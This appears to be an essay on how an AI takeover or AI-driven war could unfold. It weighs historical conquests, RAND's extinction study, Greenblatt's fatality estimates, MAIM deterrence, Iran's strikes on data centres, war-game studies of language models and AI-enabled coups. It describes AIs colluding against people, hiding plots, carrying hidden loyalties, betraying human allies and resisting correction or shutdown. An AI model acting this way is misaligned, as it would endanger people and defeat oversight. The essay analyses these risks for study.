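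An AI can't catch a disease and doesn't need food. It would still have reasons to avoid some kinds of destruction, since nuclear explosions would wreck power lines and chip factories, and smoke in the upper atmosphere would reduce solar power. But it would not have these reasons to avoid attacks that harm people without harming machines.

Even without an attack, an AI's energy use could make Earth dangerously hot for people. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, machines that released about 37,000 terawatts of heat would warm the planet by 20°C, enough to make the open air deadly at times in most places where people live. If energy use doubled every year, this warming would rise from 1°C to 20°C in less than five years. Human owners would want to stop long before then because they would have to live in that heat, whereas an AI might just build bigger cooling systems.

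### Conquerors who wanted taxpayers

Around 1230, some of the Mongols who had conquered much of northern China proposed clearing out the farmers and turning the land into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, estimated that the farmers could supply 500,000 ounces of silver a year in taxes, as well as silk and grain. This was worth more to the Mongols than pasture, so he persuaded the khan to let the farmers keep their land and tax them instead.

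An AI could make the same calculation and reach a different answer. A hectare of good farmland might grow $1,800 worth of wheat a year. The same hectare covered in solar panels that average 40 watts per square metre would produce 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $175,000 at 5 cents each. The panels would be expensive, but if an AI could take the land for nothing, the farmers' taxes would not be enough reason to leave it alone. It would have a better reason if it still needed people to run its industry, the condition Mohseni calls low independence.

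### Settlers who wanted land

Some human conquerors also wanted the land without the people. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the historian Patrick Wolfe (2006) connected this preference to a "logic of elimination". Conquerors who want labour have a reason to keep the conquered people in place. Settlers in countries such as Australia and the United States mainly wanted land, so they had a reason to remove the people living on it.

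Wolfe distinguished elimination from genocide, although elimination has sometimes led to genocide. Settlers can also end a people's existence as a separate society by driving them out, confining them or absorbing them. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism?*, Wolfe described assimilation as "a way of getting rid of them by converting them into settlers".

Another historian, Cyrus Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, thinks the two kinds of conquest are much less distinct. Settlers often forced Indigenous people to work for them, and rulers who wanted labour also killed huge numbers of people. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned from 1885 to 1908, managers used horrific violence to make people work, and several hundred thousand people died, perhaps millions. Rulers who need labour therefore have more reason to preserve a workforce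 than to spare any particular worker. An AI that needed only a million technicians would have no selfish reason to keep the other eight billion people alive.

Schayegh also objects that Wolfe's school mostly studies colonies where settlers became the majority and gained independence. This leaves out French Algeria, where settlers had held power for more than a century before the war of 1954 to 1962 ended in Algerian independence. Comparing AI only with settlers who won would make it seem that resistance always fails.

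Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* describes McNamee's theory that when a country industrialises and city incomes rise, frontier land becomes less attractive to settlers and states colonise less of it. Cheap energy in space might likewise make land less attractive to an AI. But people could earn more in cities than by farming, whereas an AI's industry might need more land as it grew.

Settler conquest is a precedent for the motive that people fear in AI, because it pitted people against opponents who wanted their land and had little use for their labour. It is a weaker precedent for the worst outcome, because much of the restraint on settlers came from other people. In the 1830s and 1840s, British evangelicals and opponents of slavery campaigned for more humane treatment of Aboriginal Australians. Much later, survivors' descendants won land rights from governments and courts, including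 Australia's High Court in the Mabo case of 1992. People defeated by an AI could appeal to similar institutions only if humans still ran them, or if the AI chose to listen.

### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who multiply

In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle with the British navy. The mutiny spread ashore, and within two weeks the Kaiser had abdicated and the war was over. Soldiers usually obey even terrible orders, so the risk of mutiny has never reliably restrained rulers, but it does give them a reason to worry about what their armies will tolerate.

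An AI that commanded copies of itself might face less disagreement than a human commander, because copies of a model start with the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The copies could still become rivals if each one's goal were to get money for its own account, just as identical twins can fight over an inheritance. They would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all. And as long as people ran the power stations, they could refuse to supply the AI with electricity.

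Copies would also be much quicker to produce than soldiers. At its present growth rate, the human population would take about 80 years to double, while copying a model takes minutes. But each copy needs chips and electricity to run. If a copy drew one kilowatt, the 55 gigawatts data centres averaged in 2025 could run 55 million copies. At ten kilowatts each, the same power could run 5.5 million, still more than any country's standing army.

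Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs would be dangerous even if they were no more capable than humans, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. Wolfe described Indigenous peoples as "demographically overwhelmed" by settlers, which took decades of immigration and births. AIs could overwhelm people only as fast as somebody built the chips to run them. People control the chip supply today and would have time to restrict it if they recognised the danger.

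### Could an AI kill everyone on purpose?

Without these limits, extinction would be possible, but it might still be very hard to cause. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

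One analysis of three threats found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would be too few to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team could neither show that disease was a likely route to human extinction nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). An illness that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases might be deadlier, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them too.

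The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND's report calls this a true extinction threat, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions, and would fail if it missed any of them:

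- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
- It would have to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone.

The last condition is a strong protection today. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too. This dependence is a weaker protection against mass death than against extinction, since an AI could keep a small workforce alive.

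The conditions also assume that people still hold power when the AI attacks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry or hide. The AI could build robots to replace its human workers before it harmed them. RAND's findings are therefore more reassuring about a sudden attack than about what might follow a takeover.

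### Death as a side effect

Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue almost the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence would probably kill everyone without that being its aim. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if powerful AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, also says the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources.

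The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists some ways this could happen. An AI might use up the oxygen in the air or release too much waste heat. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, although that would be a deliberate attack. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things contain energy an AI could use. This is a weaker reason, because burning all the life on Earth would release only about as much energy as the planet gets from the Sun in a day and a half. Heat and the loss of land are more serious threats.

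RAND's heating scenario shows that a hot enough planet would kill everyone. The team thought nobody could heat it that much unintentionally, because doing so would take a huge industrial effort and someone would have to hide it from people. An AI that had already taken power would not need to hide it. So RAND and the book mainly disagree about whether an AI could take control.

Even an AI in control might spare people because it would lose little by doing so. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. If the AI could use resources across the universe for billions of years, the delay would reduce the total it could use by less than a billionth. Christiano and Shulman think an AI might care slightly about people, and that could be enough to save them,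 though perhaps only in shelters while the oceans boiled.

An AI could lose far more from the same delay if it were competing with another AI. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every month until nothing is left to claim. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will end up with a third of everything instead of half. Since it would lose a sixth of the total rather than a billionth, a slight concern for people would no longer be enough to make it pause.

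Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that 25%, the violence of the takeover for about 5, and AIs that actively want to harm people for about 4. These figures depend heavily on an assumed 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it. Greenblatt thinks such a reason would be enough about 80% of the time, so people would have roughly a 70% chance of being spared during the expansion.

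One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of such a reason at no more than 15%, which would lower the 70% to 12%. The reader argued that if developers were skilled enough to make an AI care about people as they are, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 5* also says that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Nobody has data that could settle this. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has estimated the risk himself, says anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

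Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back as factories spread around them, rather than die passively, unless they had lost all their power almost instantly. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. If Levin is right, an AI expansion that killed people as a side effect would usually lead to war, because people would try to stop the expansion and the AI would try to stop them.

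### Would some of the limits survive?

The book's forecast requires a superintelligence that has goals of its own and can defeat everyone who opposes it. The Argument's reviewer agrees that such an AI could defeat humanity, but complains that the book barely argues for its premise that developers can't build a superintelligence that answers questions well and has no long-term goals beyond that.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI win. In the central story of the book Kraus reviews, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a plague. Kraus points out that each step succeeds because people have left something unprotected. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make Sable's plan harder, and so would cheap AI monitors that read its messages. Kraus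 also finds it implausible that nobody in the story would suspect an AI.

People are already more aware of the danger than the story suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could kill off humanity within a decade, according to Axios. But people can notice a danger and still fail to control it, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Other AIs might also resist an AI takeover. Kraus expects that billions of capable agents could exist before the first superintelligence, and many might not want a single AI to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents could make a deal with one another and leave people out. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this, because people might have time to act if even a few of the agents reported the plot. But a race between rival AIs would also put those that spared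 people at a disadvantage.

A third reason for hope is that AIs learn from human writing, so they may be less alien than the phrase "a new species" suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction and left them with a taste for ice cream. In their view, an AI trained to be nice could likewise end up wanting something strange. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the AI and change it.

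Learning from people might not make an AI kind to them. Greenblatt thinks this learning could give an AI strong preferences about people that people would hate, such as a wish to alter their minds, though he considers this unlikely. Human culture includes both the proposal to replace the farmers with pasture and Yelü Chucai's argument for taxing them instead.

### What would change with AGI, and what needs superintelligence?

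Some limits on human victors would disappear as soon as an AGI fought for itself. Whether others disappeared would depend on how much work its machines could do.

| Limit on human victors | Against an AGI | Against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The winners are people | Gone | Gone |
| They need air, food and a mild climate | Remains while the AI relies on human workers | Gone once machines can maintain themselves |
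| They want labour and taxes | Remains until robots can run mines, power stations and chip factories | Could disappear much sooner |
| Their soldiers and officials can refuse | Remains for jobs that people still do | Mostly gone |
| Their numbers grow slowly | Gone for software, but chips and power stations take years to build | Weaker still if it finds faster ways to build them |

An AGI could plan a factory as well as a human engineer, but it would still need machines to build and repair it. With enough robots, a large population of AGIs might stop depending on people over decades, without ever becoming smarter than humans. Until then, a war would probably resemble a human war more closely, because the AGIs would need human allies or workers, their data centres would be vulnerable, and people could see their forces growing.

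A superintelligence might shorten those decades by inventing better robots, or by persuading people to build what it needed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it designing microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus thinks designing them could be hard even for an AI somewhat more capable than any human, because experiments take time. A victory too fast for anyone to fight back is the feared outcome that most clearly requires a superintelligence.

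## How could AI change wars between humans?

People command almost all of the world's armies and data centres, so any war involving AI in the near future would probably have people on both sides. AI could make such wars more likely or more destructive. A government might attack because it feared a rival's AI, bomb the data centres its enemy relied on, or follow bad advice from an AI in a crisis. People in the same country might also fight each other over which AI should govern them or who should control it.

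### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

A state that expected AI to give a rival lasting dominance would have a motive for preventive war, as people would if they expected an AI to overtake them. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for RAND and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

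Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes at length from the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the study, the risk of preventive attack depends on how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack or other preventive measure would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to develop AGI to keep its lead.

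For example, suppose a government counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival with AGI would use it against them, and a 50% chance that attacking now would prevent this. If the government expects to lose only 5 when the rival uses its AGI, an attack saves 1.25 on average, so the government should accept at most a 1.25% risk that the attack leads to nuclear war. If it expects to lose 80, it would accept a risk of up to 20%. If the rival's data centres were spread out so that an attack had only a 10% chance of working, the maximum acceptable risk would fall from 20% to 4%.

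Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Leaders may fail to prepare for AI if they don't understand how powerful it could become, but understanding this may make them more willing to start a war.

The closest precedents for attacking a rival's data centres are attacks on nuclear programmes. American officials considered attacking China's in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to commit more firmly to a secret weapons programme. Attacking data centres could similarly delay a rival's AI development while convincing its government that it needed the technology.

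Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, doubts that AGI would give any state the dominance that its rivals fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI won't free countries from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, in an operation it could never fully test. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, it would have only a 5% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one survived.

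Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't protect a state from nuclear retaliation, because its rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon therefore thinks that getting AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and that fear of losing the race doesn't justify an attack. Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AGI could give the first armies to use it a similar advantage. But he expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

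This is a good argument against assuming that a lead in AI automatically brings military dominance, but it is less convincing about superintelligence. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what a state could do against an AI that could brainwash or extort its leaders. He objects that if people may assume an AI has any ability that physics allows, no policy could protect them. This objection doesn't rule out such an AI, though it does show that planning for one would be hard.

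Even if Fearon is right, a government could start a war because it believes otherwise. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about AGI than on what it can do. He advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure, though companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. China's leaders might also see no need to attack, because they could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them and try to put them to better use.

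Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but states that are racing usually want to hide their progress.

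### Keeping the peace by threatening AI projects

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, so a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres.

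Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats more stable.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A state with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate. Under MAIM, a state may be too late if it waits until its rival has built a superintelligence, so it has to act before then and might have to attack on suspicion.

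The table shows what could happen if a rival could not tell whether a state was secretly building a superintelligence. The first number in each pair is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival attacks | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| State builds in secret | −12, −2 | 8, −10 |
| State holds back | −4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the rival always waited, the state would build, but if the state always built, the rival would attack. If the rival always attacked, the state would hold back, and then the rival would have no reason to attack.

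*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM fails for this kind of reason, because it doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since every game with a finite number of players and choices has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. But the equilibrium here is alarming, because the state builds in secret 20% of the time and the rival attacks 50% of the time, so four-fifths of the attacks hit a state that isn't building in secret.

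Reliable monitoring would solve the problem in this example. If the rival could see what the state was doing, it would attack only when the state was building. The state would then do better not to build, and there would be peace. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but their photographs don't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on inspections, espionage, and agreement about which projects are dangerous enough to attack.

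In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller raises further problems. A state might not be able to tell who had sabotaged it, which would make it hard to threaten retaliation. If it announced exactly which acts it would punish, rivals could do anything just short of them. A state that was losing the race might accept retaliation in kind, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. In the United States, sabotage might not do enough damage, because the AI industry is large and spread across many private companies.

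*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes replacing its threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is for the country to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

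MAIM works only if states can sabotage each other's projects, and resilience makes sabotage less effective, so a government can't get the full benefit of both. A nervous rival may attack by mistake if data centres are easy to destroy. But if they are very hard to destroy, a rival that faces a real bid for dominance may have to choose between giving in and starting a larger war.

### Chips and data centres as targets

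States have already attacked data centres during a war. In March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In September, Amazon said it couldn't restart several of them, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Some customers permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

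In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* reports that they used cruise missiles. This is only Iran's account, but Amazon has acknowledged the damage from March.

The attacks matter for AI because they showed that a few drones can put expensive computing sites out of use for more than six months, although AI didn't cause this war and the sites they hit also served ordinary businesses. The Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt data-centre complex with OpenAI as its first tenant. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't signed a lease by mid-September, but doesn't establish that the attacks were the reason.

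Bombing a data centre destroys computing power but not necessarily an AI model, because the owner can keep copies elsewhere. An attacker would have to destroy many sites, or something that takes longer to replace, such as chip factories, to set a country's AI back by years.

Taiwan is the most important place for those factories. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. China's government claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. The dispute began decades before modern AI, but AI has raised the value of what a war there could capture or destroy.

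Capturing the factories in working order would be very difficult. They need machines from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals from Japan, and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines there remotely. In a 2021 article, *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China couldn't gain them by force. Meierding makes a similar point about oil, that an invader may wreck the wells it hopes to own.

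But a state can also gain by destroying something its rival needs more than it does. Suppose Taiwan's factories are worth 100 a year to the United States and 60 to China. China then has a strong reason to keep them safe. If American export controls reduce their value to China to 10, China would lose only 10 by destroying them, while the United States would lose 100. Export controls may slow China's AI, but they also weaken one of China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan.

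China still has strong reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. A war could bring in the United States, destroy China's trade and kill huge numbers of people, and Chinese companies still use many of Taiwan's less advanced chips. Chips are therefore more likely to affect the timing and targets of a war than to be its only cause. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon writes that AI-assisted targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack. He thinks the United States could protect them by moving and hiding its missile launchers, if it had time to adapt.

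### Language models in simulated wars

AI could also affect a war by advising the people who decide whether to start or escalate it. Futurism quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists telling Politico that he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. But a human who makes the final decision can still rely on an AI to describe the situation and list the options.

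Several experiments have tested how language models behave when they act as national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same model. Over 14 turns, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis.

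All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their armies, even in the neutral scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. It justified one attack by saying: "We have it! Let's use it." The models are now very old by AI standards, so the study is better evidence that a model's training matters than of how current models would behave.

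Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed study in 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*. He paired GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

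At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever surrendered or made a major concession, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive when it faced one, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it look safer than it was.

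The 95% figure is not a forecast of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. Payne built every game around a serious crisis between nuclear powers, and the models may have treated the crisis as a strategy game in which nobody really dies. Twenty-one games among three models is also a small sample. Different options or descriptions of the countries might have changed the results, and developers have since released more capable models.

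The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same games. *Human vs. Machine*, a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that first appeared in 2024, compared the responses of 214 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating teams of experts. The people and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' responses. This suggests that models are not uniquely warlike but could be risky substitutes for human judgement in particular decisions.

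AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI itself won't start a nuclear war any time soon. The experiments don't contradict this, because no government has given a language model control of its missiles. The more immediate danger is that people will trust a model too much. Suppose an AI adviser wrongly recommends a nuclear strike in one crisis out of 100. If leaders reject 99% of its mistaken recommendations, a mistaken strike happens in one crisis out of 10,000. If time pressure and the adviser's good record lead them to reject only 80%, it happens in one out of 500.

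People have sometimes rejected a machine's warning when it mattered, as in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. An AI might make the same inference, and a better one might avoid the false alarm. But if an AI had been right 10,000 times in a row, a duty officer would find it much harder to overrule.

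### Wars that nobody decides to escalate

Governments could also let machines respond without waiting for a human decision. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might lead to the death of nearly everyone. The paper presents its scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not predictions, and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

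In one scenario, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries need less from each other. Trade falls, which weakens one of the reasons to stay at peace. Governments replace soldiers with tens of millions of drones and program them to attack if a rival crosses a particular line. Leaders tighten these rules to look tough in negotiations. When one country crosses a line, the automatic response crosses one of that country's own lines, which triggers a larger response, and so on. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home, and the machines can keep fighting even as the people die out.

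Such an exchange grows or fades depending on whether each response is larger or smaller than the last. If each response is 20% larger than the one before, the twentieth is 38 times as large as the original violation. If each is 20% smaller, the twentieth is about 1% as large. With one response a minute, either outcome takes 20 minutes. Human leaders can also escalate by stages, as Clauset's data on past wars suggest, but they usually have days or months to stop.

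Programming drones to respond less strongly than they were provoked would therefore help, but a government might worry that this would invite attacks. A safer rule might be to let machines shoot down incoming weapons but require a person to approve any attack on enemy territory. Each side would still need some evidence that the other was following the same rule.

AI could also make some attacks less likely. Fearon points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection that an army whose computers might contain enemy malware can't be sure that a complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, each has a reason not to attack. But a state that could find all the malware in its own systems and disable its enemy's systems would have a reason to attack.

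### When people side with different AIs

A war with an AI might also be a war between people. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a social media company's AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing an AGI for it. The two AIs take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, then announce that they are in charge. More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept them as their government. They include employees of the company that made the robots, who know what the robots can do. The people who accept the AIs' rule then fight a world war against those who reject it, and the AIs' side wins.

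People might join an AI's side because they agreed with it, because it paid them, or because they expected it to win. Suppose an AI had a 30% chance of winning without human help, and each 1% of people who joined raised this by one percentage point. Someone who only wanted to be on the winning side would resist at first but change sides once more than 20% of people had joined, since the AI's chance of winning would then exceed 50%. The AI would therefore need to bribe, persuade or threaten only about a fifth of the population, and others might then join for fear of being on the losing side. Everyone might have been better off if nobody had joined, but no individual could bring that about alone.

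Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with the help of local allies. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders.

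In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Cortés and other conquerors as precedents for an AI takeover. He argued that a small force with better technology and more experience can defeat a much larger society by exploiting its divisions. Historians such as Matthew Restall have stressed that local people did much of the fighting, often for their own reasons. On this account, the conquest of Mexico was partly a war among its peoples, which the Spaniards joined and eventually dominated. The precedent is better evidence that divisions can be fatal than that a small group of outsiders can win by cleverness alone.

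The allies' fate depended on how useful they remained. The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government and gained some privileges, partly because Spain still wanted their help in other campaigns, though epidemics killed most of them over the following century. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the AIs at first treat their human allies well and keep them entertained while secretly building enough robots to run the economy. The AIs then kill the remaining people and use their bodies as raw material. An AI's promise to its allies faces the same commitment problem as its promise to its enemies, because it may not need either group later.

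Companies could also become armed factions. In a third scenario, robotics firms can mine, manufacture goods and defend themselves without outside help, and employees become more loyal to their firms than to their countries. One firm destroys foreign spy drones and then, without permission, attacks the country that sent them. When its own government tries to stop it, the firm responds with a cyberattack, and fighting spreads to other companies and countries. Eventually, a desperate firm vaccinates its own staff, releases a deadly disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but the talks fail and most people die.

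This chain of events requires governments to let companies build private armies, and governments have strong reasons to prevent that. The final step doesn't depend on private armies, because a small group might be able to use AI to make a biological weapon without any robots. Fearon thinks weapons of mass destruction in the hands of individuals and small groups are a greater danger from AGI than conquest by a rival state. Terrorists may care less than governments about retaliation or infecting their own side. Fearon hopes that AGI would also help produce vaccines, and that the United States and China would cooperate to keep such weapons from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

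### How a small group could dispossess everyone else

A group that controlled advanced AI might prefer ruling people to killing them. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and officials might obey orders that people would refuse.

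Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which considers how the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military commander might use AI to stage a coup. A leader could openly insist that a government's AIs obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could also train its AIs with a hidden loyalty, then sell them to the army and the civil service, where they would behave normally until the coup.

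AI would make such a plot easier to hide. If the plot needed 1,000 people and each had a 0.5% chance of exposing it, it would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AIs could do the work of all but 20 of them, that chance would rise to about 90%.

Once in power, the group could take other people's property without a war. It could change the laws on ownership, order banks to freeze accounts and use drones to evict anyone who resisted. People might still have deeds to their land and shares in power stations, but these would be worth little if the courts and police obeyed the group. They would also have lost the leverage that their work and taxes once gave them. The group might still choose to support everyone else, but nobody could force it to.

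Several things could stop a group from using AI to seize power. Other companies and countries would probably have capable AIs of their own, and a foreign government with nuclear weapons could resist a group that tried to extend its power abroad. Within a country, authority over the government's AIs could be divided so that no one person controls them all, and independent auditors could test the AIs for hidden loyalties. These protections would work best if adopted before AIs ran the army and police. A race between states makes them harder to adopt, because leaders can present any check on their power as a delay that helps the enemy. Fearon questions the point of winning such a race, arguing that if AGI really gave its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

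Developers could also train AIs to refuse to take part in a coup, as the Soviet unit did. But an AI that can refuse its commander's orders has to judge for itself which orders are legitimate. If it judged badly, or if its own goals differed from people's, its ability to refuse could help it resist being corrected or switched off. Perfect obedience would avoid that risk, but would give whoever controlled the AI an army that would follow any order, including an order to stage a coup.
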